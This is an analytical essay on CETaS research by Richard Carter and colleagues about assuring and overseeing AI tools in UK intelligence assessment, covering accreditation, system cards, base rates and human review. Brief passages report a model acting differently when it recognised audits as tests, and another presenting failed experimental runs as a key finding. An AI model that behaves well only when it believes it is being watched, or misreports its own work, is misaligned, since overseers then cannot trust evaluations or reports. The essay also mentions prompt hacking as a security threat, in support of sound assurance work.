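# Richard Carter and CETaS on human oversight and assurance of AI in UK intelligence

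## Carter's work and the UK system it addresses

Richard J. Carter is a British computer scientist who has co-written three publications on the use of AI in UK intelligence analysis. All three were published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Software can now sort, translate and summarise far more material than intelligence analysts could read, and ministers may have to decide on military action or public safety based partly on its output. Carter and his co-authors ask how officials should test such tools, how much analysts should rely on them, and what a minister needs to know before acting on the results.

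### Carter and his co-authors

In April 2024, Carter was Senior Visiting Fellow and Strategy Advisor at CETaS (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, 2024). He has spent most of a 25-year career in UK defence and security, with spells in the video games industry and at the University of Newcastle, where he co-founded a national nanotechnology centre. He has a doctorate in complexity science.

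Carter also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded and runs Tulpa Ltd, a company that works on human-machine teaming, which means arranging work so that people and AI tools each do the part they do best. Companies House, the UK company register, records him as a director from 14 February 2022, ten months before the first of the three publications. In January 2026 Endole's *Tulpa Ltd*, a page of company data, still listed him as a director and as a "person with significant control", usually someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The Lines Group, the agency that designed Tulpa's branding, describes Tulpa's products as AI agents that encode expert knowledge and act in transparent, explainable ways in high-stakes settings such as cyber security. A government that followed the 2024 report's advice on interpretable AI would want more products like these. Carter's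 interest is therefore relevant wherever the authors argue for explainability, although three other people signed the same recommendations, the report favours no supplier, and its note on the authors gives Carter's post at the company.

The earliest publication, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, dates from December 2022. Anna Knack, a researcher at the Turing Institute, was the lead author, and Carter and Alexander Babuta of CETaS were her co-authors. They asked what has to be in place before analysts can trust machine learning, which is AI that learns patterns from data. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, did not say who commissioned the report when it covered it.

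In July 2023 Carter published an article with "Adam C", the public name of the Chief Data Scientist at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The article was about where large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could help intelligence analysts and what would have to improve first. Six months later they returned to the same question in *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (C and Carter, 2024), a guest blog for the trade association techUK. The blog lists no commissioner either, but GCHQ was involved, since one of its serving officials co-wrote it.

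The April 2024 report is the most substantial of the three for present purposes. GCHQ commissioned it together with the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes intelligence assessments for the centre of government. Carter's co-authors were Megan Hughes, a CETaS researcher; Amy Harland, a senior diplomat on a visiting fellowship; and Babuta, by then director of CETaS. The four asked how analysts should communicate "AI-enriched intelligence" to strategic decision-makers without losing rigour, transparency or reliability. AI-enriched intelligence is insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. A strategic decision-maker is a minister or senior official whose choices materially affect national security, such as the Foreign Secretary or a department's Permanent Secretary.

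Anne Keast-Butler, the Director of GCHQ, and Madeleine Alessandri, then Chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote the foreword. The committee's chair also heads the JIO, so the report carries an endorsement from the heads of both bodies that commissioned it. The authors state that the views are their own, and the UK government's announcement of 23 April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, calls the report independent. In that announcement, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised that the government would "carefully consider" the findings, a weaker commitment than adopting them. Closeness to government gave the authors access that outside researchers rarely get, but it also means that the people who framed the question, and most of those who answered it, work inside the system under study.

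### How intelligence reaches a minister

Hughes and colleagues describe the UK process as a cycle with four functions: tasking, collection, assessment and dissemination. Suppose ministers want to know whether a foreign state is preparing to interfere in an election. In tasking, officials turn that concern into a requirement for information. The intelligence agencies, defined in the paper as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, then collect the information. Assessment bodies, including the JIO, combine the agencies' reporting with everything else available and reach a judgement. In dissemination, the finished assessment goes to decision-makers. In practice the four functions run at the same time, with constant exchange between them.

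Carter's work mostly concerns the third function, all-source assessment, in which analysts weigh secret and open information together. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) says its analysts often use open material from media outlets or think tanks. It distinguishes analysis, which it compares to finding and fitting the pieces of a jigsaw, from assessment, which gives an understanding of the whole picture even when pieces are missing. JIO assessments go to the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policy makers. The Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior people from across government meet, reviews and endorses assessments so that ministers get an agreed view instead of several competing ones.

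AI can enter this cycle at collection or at assessment. An agency might use it to translate intercepted speech, identify a speaker, or filter material from bulk collection down to an amount that people can read. A 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, identified uses of this kind as priorities, along with behavioural analytics on individuals; Hughes and colleagues cite this review. An analyst in an assessment body might use a language model to summarise reports or check a secret source against open ones. Hughes and colleagues hold the assessment body responsible for putting AI output in context alongside all the other evidence and making its limits clear to the decision-maker, whichever stage the AI was used at. An analyst may therefore have to vouch for the output of a model that another organisation chose, trained and ran.

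### The rules analysts already follow

Two inquiries related to the Iraq war shaped the duty to state limits. In 2004 Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction that preceded the invasion, and found that several key judgements of the Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was. Hughes and colleagues draw three principles from his review. Analysts need access to a wide range of information, they should say how reliable their sources are and keep confirmed fact apart from interpretation and speculation, and their organisations should encourage challenge. Sir John Chilcot's much broader Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, placed more responsibility on the customers of intelligence. It called for thorough collective debate before decisions of great consequence, and for the people making them to understand how robust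 the evidence is.

Both lessons apply to AI. A minister who acts on a machine's output without knowing its error rate is in much the position Chilcot warned about, and an analyst who passes on the output without a caveat repeats the fault Butler found.

The government's response to Butler included a new post, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), created in 2005 within the JIO. PHIA sets standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, every member of the profession who does all-source work is subject to eight Common Analytical Standards. PHIA (2025) defines them as follows:

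- **Independent:** free from external or political influence.
- **Clear:** coherently reasoned, with judgements that rest on information kept apart from those that rest only on assumption.
- **Comprehensive:** based on all available and relevant sources.
- **Auditable:** fully referenced, so that a reviewer can trace each judgement to its evidence, including evidence against it.
- **Relevant:** an answer to the question the customer posed.
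- **Rigorous:** logical, with a systematic look at rival hypotheses where uncertainty is high.
- **Objective:** alert to the analyst's own assumptions and biases, and open to disproof.
- **Timely:** ready while the customer can still use it.

This text, which PHIA issued eleven months after the CETaS report, does not mention AI. The standards apply to an assessment whatever tools were used to produce it.

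Two further instruments govern how analysts express doubt. The first is the Probability Yardstick, which ties everyday words to ranges of probability. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven bands:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
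| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The bands have gaps between them, so no term corresponds to 37 per cent. Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a bare "55%" would look more precise than it is. The scale also requires analysts to state how likely something is. PHIA rules out saying that something "might" happen, because that implies a judgement without making one.

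If a machine learning classifier scores a video at 0.85 for being fake, the analyst cannot simply look up 85 per cent on the yardstick and write "highly likely". The score is one model's output on one item and may be poorly calibrated, while the yardstick term has to express what the analyst believes after weighing all the other evidence as well.

The second instrument, the Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR), covers how well founded the probability is. Analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low, using an evaluation tool with three categories: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A short statement accompanies the rating and explains the source of the remaining doubt, its effect and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. An analyst might, for example, judge an attack "likely" but with low confidence, because the judgement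 rests on one well-placed source whose reporting nobody can corroborate. A decision-maker would then know that one new report could overturn it. An AI tool with no track record raises similar doubt, since it may be right but the analyst has little basis for relying on it.

### Why the authors count refusal as a risk

Hughes and colleagues argue that the standard of comprehensive coverage is a reason to use AI. The volume of data that analysts could examine has grown enormously over two decades. Their interviewees said that time pressure already forces analysts to narrow an inquiry to the sources that look most relevant, and that open sources in particular are underused. AI can process the larger volume and pick out trends and anomalies that people would miss. An organisation that declines to use it therefore leaves available and relevant material unexamined, which breaches the standard. Hughes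 and colleagues add that missed connections could weaken the authority of assessments within government or lead to a failure to warn of a threat, and one interviewee spoke of "intelligence failure".

The argument is a good corrective to the assumption that doing without AI is the cautious choice, but its strength depends on a condition that the summary omits. According to the body of the report, refusing AI breaches the standard *if* somebody can demonstrate that the tools yield insights beyond what other methods provide. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The report cites a 2019 Deloitte estimate, from the United States, that AI support could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research, but time saved is little evidence that judgements improve. The rest of the evidence comes from earlier policy research and practitioners' accounts. Only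 testing can settle whether a particular tool meets the condition, which is one reason the report goes on to propose formal accreditation.

PHIA also tells analysts, under the same heading of comprehensiveness, to consider the quality, credibility and reliability of their information and the chance that an adversary has planted it. Reading more therefore does not help analysts who cannot judge how far to trust the material.

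Hughes and colleagues start by accepting this and arguing that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. Its outputs are probabilistic, and skewed or incomplete training data will distort them. They also cite a 2022 paper by Vela and colleagues, which found that models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as the data they were used on drifted away from their training data. When one model feeds another, errors can build up or interact in unforeseen ways. A biased model can even influence what data are collected next, and then become more confident because the new data share its bias.

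The authors go through the Common Analytical Standards and find problems with AI under each. A tool tuned too closely to familiar patterns can keep searching the same material and miss relevant information elsewhere, which defeats the comprehensiveness that justified using it. Opaque models make an assessment hard to audit, and an analyst who thinks the tool is infallible may stop challenging it. Checking every output by hand would restore some assurance, but could use up all the time the tool had saved. The authors therefore argue that officials should weigh the risks of AI against the risks that intelligence work carries anyway, and against the consequences of what analysts would miss without it.

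### What the 2024 study rests on

The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. It began with a systematic review of academic and other literature on trust in AI, and a few experts from universities and industry gave their views. Its core was semi-structured interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. Sixteen senior officials also took part in a tabletop exercise that simulated a crisis.

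These methods suit a question about what people need in order to trust a source. They yield informed opinion, and the authors did not measure how well any working AI tool performed or whether it improved assessments. Because the report is unclassified, they also could not discuss how far the assessment bodies had already adopted AI. They acknowledge that officials in the exercise may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect).

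Hughes and colleagues left four subjects for later research. One is operational and tactical decisions, where there may be far less time to consult an expert or wait for corroboration. They also excluded AI-enriched intelligence from allies and partners outside the UK agencies, although a British analyst is likely to know less about a foreign service's model than about a domestic one. Nor did they study the use of AI outputs to justify investigations or warrant applications, where an error would most directly affect an individual.

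The last exclusion, attacks on or tampering with the AI systems themselves, is probably the most awkward, since intelligence agencies have adversaries with strong reasons to attempt both. In the January 2024 blog, C and Carter put prompt hacking, which means tricking a language model into false or malicious output, first among their security concerns. They wrote that models for national security work must become much more robust to tampering.

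## Testing and accrediting AI tools

By April 2024 the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on the use of AI, but the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used and no process for accrediting them. Hughes and colleagues pointed out this gap, and the last of their six recommendations was a formal accreditation programme. Officials who took part in the research had asked how a model with no track record could earn credibility, since some models suit only one narrow task. Several senior officials in the tabletop exercise wanted more assurance about AI than about other sources, and agreed that a formal scheme for approving models would be useful.

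### The two steps of the proposal

In the first step, a central programme examines an AI system and accredits it if it meets minimum policy requirements. The report lists four, without defining them: robustness, security, transparency, and a record of inherent bias and its mitigation. In ordinary technical use, a robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from those its developers expected, and a transparent one lets users find out what data went into it and where it fails. Because the fourth requirement is only for a record, a system with a known bias could presumably pass, as long as its users could read about the bias and allow for it.

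In the second step, the organisation that wants to use the system tests it on a specific problem and decides whether to approve it for that problem. This is assurance in the usual sense of gathering and communicating evidence that a system meets its requirements. The central programme examines and accredits the organisation's testing process, but does not repeat the tests.

PHIA, which already sets the standards for analysts, would help develop the principles and requirements. Technical authorities in the intelligence community and across government would supply the expertise for testing and accreditation. This split is sensible because few people understand both what an intelligence assessment has to achieve and how a machine learning model fails. Hughes and colleagues say the programme would need dedicated resources, but they do not estimate its cost or name the body that would run it.

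### Why each use needs its own approval

An invented example shows why the first step is not enough. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, finds 90 per cent of the relevant items in a collection and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. One team runs it on a million intercepted messages, and another runs it on a shortlist of 1,000. Each set contains 100 relevant messages.

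| | Large collection | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Relevant messages | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 9,999 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 90.9% |
| Share of all messages sorted correctly | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The model and its error rates are the same in both cases. Only the base rate differs, which is the proportion of items that are relevant before anyone applies the model. If *p* is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

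0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

With these error rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than one message in 91 is relevant. The classifier would have to flag only about one irrelevant message in 11,000, instead of one in 100, for half of its flags in the large collection to be correct.

Staff on a central programme could measure the two error rates, but they could not know the base rate in every collection the tool might later be used on, or what the team meant to do with the flags. In the large collection, the classifier still cuts a million messages to about 10,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 that matter, which may be very useful if analysts then read them. A flag would be a poor reason to investigate the sender of any one message. An organisation might reasonably approve the tool for choosing which messages analysts read, but not for deciding whom to investigate.

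The second step would not be enough alone either. The team with the shortlist could run a careful trial, find that nine flags in ten were correct, and still not know that the supplier had trained the model on data an adversary could tamper with. Checks on a model's security and origin take specialist skills, and the results matter to every user, so it makes sense to do the checks once and share the results.

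The example also exposes a weakness in how the report would summarise test results. Hughes and colleagues say analysts should have access to error rates, to precision and recall at different thresholds, and to the origin of the model and its training data. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant items that the model finds. An analyst would need this information, but they then propose to reduce the measures to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. The report does not define accuracy, which usually means the share of all items sorted correctly. By that measure, the classifier scores slightly better on the large collection, where almost every flag is wrong. Any guidance that follows the report should therefore require a figure for precision at a realistic base rate.

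### Recording the evidence

Accreditation needs a record that a reviewer can check. Hughes and colleagues mention model cards, which are short standard files on a model's training data, limits and intended use. Three months earlier, two other CETaS researchers had worked out a fuller version. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, proposed a "system card" for AI that an outside supplier has at least partly designed, developed or deployed. They based it on a literature review, 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. A system card covers all the models in a product and the other components around them, since safeguards often sit in the interface and not in the model. Their template has six sections:

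| Section | What it records |
|---|---|
| Summary information | Purpose, people responsible, main concerns and next review date |
| Mission properties and legal compliance | Permitted and prohibited uses, legal basis, and why the system is preferable to a method without AI |
| The supply chain | Who built each part, and the sources of data, hardware, computing power and models |
| Performance and security | Test results and the reasons for choosing those tests, results of simulated attacks, and remaining security risks |
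| Ethical considerations | How the team handled fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Iterative requirements | Staff skills, monitoring, error reporting, and timelines for updates and reviews |

The agency alone completes the section on mission and law. It completes the supply chain section with the supplier. If the use is sensitive, at least one security-cleared member of the supplier's staff should ideally help. Suppliers can submit their own performance results, but in most cases the agency also has to run tests, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions in which the agency will use the tool. If the agency has no relationship with the supplier, it has to gather all the evidence itself.

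Powell and Oswald particularly wanted to separate evidence from claims. One official told them that people could "just write down an opinion" on a model card, and suppliers have an obvious motive to write a favourable one. They considered requiring the same battery of tests for every system. This would make products easy to compare and let agencies concentrate on verifying a few good tests, but it would work badly for qualities such as fairness and could become box-ticking. They preferred a short, curated list of approved methods, with guidance on choosing among them, and left the list for later work. The two-step proposal probably needs some of each approach, because minimum requirements mean little unless every system faces some common tests, but an organisation approving a tool for one problem has to choose tests that fit that problem.

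The people who assess a card should be different from those who fill it in. Powell and Oswald's interviewees wanted reviewers with technical, legal and ethical knowledge, as well as people close to the intended use. They also doubted that agencies had enough of these people to review every system. Reviewers may be reluctant to take final responsibility for a product that none of them fully understands. A completed card could also give false confidence. Some national security officials had moved away from using the word "assurance" because it could suggest that no risk remained.

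### Keeping the evidence current

A test result only shows how a system performed on the day of the test, so Hughes and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, periodic review and regular adjustment. They base this partly on a figure that 91 per cent of models degrade, which they attribute to drifting data. The study behind the figure is narrower than the figure implies, and its explanation for the degradation is different.

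Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard methods: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a simple neural network. They applied each to 32 datasets, which made 128 combinations. The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays to patient examinations at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 stocks. For each combination the researchers simulated many deployments. They trained the model on a year of data up to a random date, and then measured its error on data from some number of days later, *dT*. Their yardstick was the ratio

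*E*(*dT*) = mean squared error after *dT* days / mean squared error at deployment.

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as when it was new. The researchers saw degradation in 91 per cent of the combinations, but this figure does not measure how much worse they got.

The study included no language models, and none of its models sorted documents, speech or images. The figure is best treated as a historical result about the forecasting methods in common use in 2022, not as the failure rate of the tools an agency might buy today. But the test was easier than intelligence work would be in one respect, because the researchers deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, and a target who suspects surveillance may change his habits overnight.

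They also concluded that changes in the data alone could not explain the decline. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while the linear model stayed accurate. Some models kept a low typical error while their worst errors grew. An organisation that watches only for changes in its incoming data could miss both problems. It also has to check the model's outputs against known answers. This is easy when the model predicts tomorrow's temperature but much harder in intelligence, where the truth may emerge years later or never. Agencies would probably have to keep a set of items labelled by experts, refresh it often, and rerun the model on it.

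The system card partly addresses this. Powell and Oswald want its owners to revise it after every supplier update or retraining, and to review it if monitoring reveals a problem or the scope of use changes. An agency that moves an algorithm to a new task would have to review the card and might have to start a new one.

### Thresholds, updates and withheld information

The accreditation proposal gives no figures for the tolerable error rate, the number of attacks a secure system must withstand, or the acceptable level of bias. It is right not to set a single pass mark for all tools, as the classifier example shows, but "minimum requirements" without any figures leave the hardest decision to whoever runs the programme. Powell and Oswald met the same difficulty. One of their industry interviewees called setting the risk threshold a key issue, and they concluded that tolerances would differ with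 the use, the urgency and the possible harm. A workable rule might be for the programme to dictate which measures an organisation must report, and for the organisation to set its own limits in writing before it sees the results, so that a team that badly wants a tool can't decide afterwards that its error rate is acceptable.

Updates are a more serious problem for the first step than for the second. Accreditation applies to the version that the testers examined, so once the supplier changes the model, the certificate covers a version no longer in use. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether an update would cancel the accreditation. They also suggest "continual learning" techniques, which let a system keep adapting after deployment, and it is hard to see how a one-off certificate could cover such a system. Retesting everything after each change would be safest but might take up all of the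 technical authorities' time. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a short set of tests after every update and require full accreditation again if the results change. Accrediting an organisation's testing process may be the more valuable half of the proposal, because a sound process remains sound when the model changes.

Even an up-to-date test may mislead. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model took the situation for a test and let this shape a choice. Good behaviour during accreditation is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

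Suppliers may also refuse to disclose what testers need because they worry about trade secrets, and some are unwilling to reveal their training data because of copyright questions. Powell and Oswald's main remedy is a contract in which the agency demands audits and spot checks, evidence of where datasets came from, a duty to report and repair faults, and a saved copy of the system as it stood when any harm occurred. Auditors could inspect protected material in a secure setting, so the supplier need not hand it over. Contractual demands work best when the agency has bargaining power, and it may have little if it wants a popular commercial model. If the supplier still refuses, the agency has to record what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Powell and Oswald raise the possibility that secrecy about training data should count as a red flag in national security, but do not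 settle the question.

The evidence is thinnest on security. Hughes and colleagues make security a condition of accreditation, although they excluded attacks on AI systems from their study. Officials told Powell and Oswald that tools for testing AI security were underdeveloped, and many of the relevant international standards were still in draft. A programme based on the 2024 recommendations would have had to develop some of its security tests as it went along.

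### Who could do the testing

In a further CETaS paper, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) looked at whether outside firms could take on some of the work. They reviewed public documents and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. They found that national security organisations still did most of their assurance themselves. These organisations had adopted AI early, when they had the necessary skills and the outside market barely existed. One interviewee thought the sector generally did assurance well. GCHQ, for example, built Bailo, a central store for models and their cards, in which each card gets a technical review and then a policy review. GCHQ has released the software for others to use.

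At least part of the intelligence community therefore already has something like the second step of the 2024 proposal. Hughes and colleagues would add an outside check on the process. It is uncertain how independent that check would be, because they would draw some of the testers from the intelligence community. Powell and Oswald reported the worry that internal assessors might judge their own work too favourably, and suggested secondments from industry as one safeguard.

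Organisations seek outside testing when they lack staff, money or test facilities, or want an independent check of a vendor's claims. Police forces outsourced accuracy and bias tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Karner and colleagues describe problems for both assurance firms and their customers. The firms rarely see the training data or learn how the customer will use a system, and official guidance is often too general to test against. Short contracts give firms little reason to invest, and a small firm may be unable to carry the risk of a sensitive project. Buyers face slow procurement and a limited choice of security-cleared suppliers. No certification scheme exists, so good firms have trouble proving their quality and buyers cannot easily tell them from bad ones.

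One official described an ambition for government to set the criteria and thresholds, for contractors to test against them, and for government to then validate the results with its own testers or another firm. That arrangement would ease several of the problems above and supply the numbers missing from the 2024 proposal. However, the paper was meant to help the market grow, and its evidence is limited to what buyers and sellers think. It did not measure whether outside assurance catches faults that internal teams miss.

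The government has since tried to increase the supply of AI assurance. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, set out plans to remove barriers to the market. In January 2026 ministers put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement*). Certification has moved more slowly. techUK's *One year on*, announcing a 2026 summit on the roadmap, still listed a voluntary code of ethics and a "credible path to professional certification" as subjects for discussion. That certification would start with AI auditors and would cover their competence, not the tools they examine.

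## Keeping human judgement in analysis and decisions

Suppose that three weeks before a general election a classifier flags a widely shared video of a candidate as a probable fake. A minister may have to decide whether to warn the public, confront a foreign government or do nothing. First an analyst has to judge how reliable the flag is, and then a written assessment has to convey that to the minister. Carter and his co-authors made recommendations for each stage.

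### Designing the tool around the analyst

The 2022 report dealt mainly with the tool and the support around it. UKAuthority reported that Knack, Carter and Babuta wanted explanations of machine learning to suit the reader's expertise, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. They found that existing explanations tended to concentrate on the mathematics, which may help a data scientist check the model behind the video flag. The analyst is more likely to ask which part of the video triggered the flag, and an oversight body is more likely to ask whose data the tool processed and on what authority.

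They also recommended a standard language for discussing machine learning. Without one, people can misunderstand words like "confidence", which a data scientist may use for a model's score on one item and an analyst for how well founded a whole assessment is. Analysts should help prototype and test both the models and the screens that display their results. Organisations should offer data science as a support service, so that analysts can ask a specialist about doubtful results.

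The remaining advice was to design tools from the start for the software and routines analysts already have, and to take account of existing policies and legal authorisations. *Human machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* supports the point about routines with an evaluation of a research prototype called CISpaces. Analysts who compared it with their existing software showed some intention to adopt it, though that is weak evidence that it improves judgement. Its drawbacks came from a poor fit with their organisations' standard input and output formats, not from the AI.

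### What the analyst does with an output

Hughes and colleagues expect the analyst to start by asking whether the problem needs AI, a step one of their interviewees called "context assurance". If an explainable method could answer the question fully, an opaque model may add risk for no benefit. With the video, a broadcaster might hold the original recording, and comparing the two would settle the matter. The analyst also has to consider what might go unnoticed without AI.

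If using the tool is justified, the analyst should challenge its output. Another interviewee wanted "meaningful bumps in the road", points at which people have to stop and question the machine. What an analyst gets from a language model depends heavily on how they phrase the question and follow up the answer. The analyst also cannot verify the model's answers unless it cites its sources accurately. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) sets a stricter requirement, that users should be able to inspect a system's underlying processes as well as an explanation of each output.

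The next step is corroboration, for which Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing several models and adding human review. However, agreement between models can mislead, since two classifiers trained on the same fakes may make the same mistakes. The original file, or a witness who was in the room, would be better evidence. The authors concluded that an opaque system should not be the sole basis for a strategic decision. It may still be useful earlier in the process, when backed up by reporting that people can interpret.

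Finally, the analyst has to weigh the tool's error rates, and these mean little without the base rate. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, offers three sets of questions that make this more practical:

- **The tool's purpose.** What kinds of question can it address, and do they include the one the decision-maker needs answered? A classifier that detects altered faces cannot identify who altered them.
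- **The training data.** Were they sound, and close enough to the material now in hand? A model that learned from studio footage may do badly on a compressed phone clip.
- **The meaning of the output.** Is it a description, a prediction, a classification or evidence of a cause, and what are its limits?

Ellison, who works on intelligence studies at the University of Lancashire, adds that people examine a result less carefully when it matches what they expected. An analyst who already suspects a foreign state should therefore take particular care with a flag that supports the suspicion.

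Hughes and colleagues concede that these checks have limits. Manual checking takes time, and an analyst may need to know more about the subject than the model does to spot an irrelevant or naive answer. They accept that this "may not always be guaranteed". C and Carter had the same worry about convincing but false answers from language models. Analysts who are new to a country or a technology need the most help, but they are also the least able to judge the quality of a model's answers.

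### Whether people and AI do better together

Hughes and colleagues also argue that combining human judgement with AI recommendations can help counteract bias. They say research has consistently shown that statistical support tools improve human decisions, and cite four works, beginning with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. But research in that tradition mainly compares the predictions of clinicians and other experts with those of a statistical formula, and the formula usually does at least as well. This is a reason to take formulas seriously, but it does not show that an expert who can overrule a formula will do better than the formula alone.

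Some simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right a proportion *a* of the time. A reviewer overturns a proportion *c* of its wrong answers and, by mistake, a proportion *w* of its right ones. The share of correct answers after review is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Human review does not automatically make a result more accurate. For example, a reviewer might correct half of a model's errors but wrongly overturn a tenth of its correct answers. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, this reviewer raises accuracy to 82 per cent. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 88 per cent, because there are far more correct answers to overturn than errors to correct. The reviewer improves accuracy only if the model is right less than five times in six. Human review may still be essential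 for legal reasons, or because some errors are much worse than others.

AI may also strengthen the biases that it is meant to counteract. Hughes and colleagues give three examples:

| Bias | How AI could make it worse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: favouring evidence for what one already believes | A tool quickly returns the expected answer, so people look less hard at alternatives | A model trained on past military intelligence repeats old assessments of a threat |
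| Anchoring: relying too heavily on the first piece of information | An early AI result keeps its influence after people have done further analysis | A report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed when analysts later find a lower risk |
| Availability: giving more weight to what comes easily to mind | News about AI affects trust in unrelated systems | Decision-makers ignore a system because a different one failed publicly |

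The last example is a case of too little trust, so a general instruction to be sceptical would not fix all three. Analysts can counter anchoring by writing down a provisional view before they see the model's answer. This takes time, but it leaves a record of how often the answer changed their minds and whether the change was right.

There is little direct evidence from intelligence work. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), lists measures for studying how analysts work with AI, including correct answers, speed, the words analysts speak, their heart rate and how demanding they find a task. Such experiments were less helpful than Dstl staff had hoped, because few military personnel were free to take part in controlled tests and researchers rarely know what would have happened if people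 had made a different decision. Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of research on human-machine teaming for defence, Patel, Boardman and colleagues say the benefits depend on how well designers integrate people and machines.

The claim about bias is therefore plausible but unproven for intelligence assessment. An agency could test it on old cases with known outcomes by comparing analysts alone, the model alone and the two together. It would have to choose cases that could not have been in the model's training data.

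### Language models since the "junior analyst"

C and Carter listed five possible uses for language models in intelligence: office assistance, software development, drafting reports, searching huge collections for knowledge, and analysing text. For drafting, they compared a model to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision. They thought the models of the time were not helpful, honest or harmless enough. Models also needed verifiable sources, a way to take in new information quickly, and the ability to show an analyst the evidence for and against a conclusion.

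The comparison was reasonable then but is now out of date. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, judged Anthropic's latest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to catch.

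Tests on professional work have had more mixed results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch tested newer models the next month, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability.

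One failure from the October test would be especially dangerous in intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who only polished the draft could easily have missed the mistake, because it was in the experiment's setup.

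Models also still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. This does not mean that most of their answers are wrong, and only one model was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same firm's test of factual knowledge. An analyst may therefore have a tool that gives more correct answers than a colleague would but often guesses instead of declining to answer, so C and Carter's demand for verifiable sources has held up better than their comparison.

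### One rating for the whole model

After checking, the analyst has to express the remaining doubt in the assessment. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the evidence in stages, which they call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst first reduces the technical measures to accuracy and historic consistency, then combines those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps determine the Probability Yardstick term and the wording of the Analytical Confidence Rating.

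A single rating suits ministers, who have little time and already receive judgements in which analysts have condensed many kinds of doubt. One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if readers needed any skill to interpret it. But a single rating also conceals differences that should affect the decision.

Two video classifiers can have the same middling rating even if one catches nearly every fake but often flags genuine footage, while the other rarely flags genuine footage but misses many fakes. A minister who plans to denounce a video in public should give more weight to a flag from the second classifier. If neither flags the video and the minister wants reassurance that it is genuine, the first classifier's result is more useful. The rating cannot show this because it describes each model's general performance, not how useful its result is for a particular decision.

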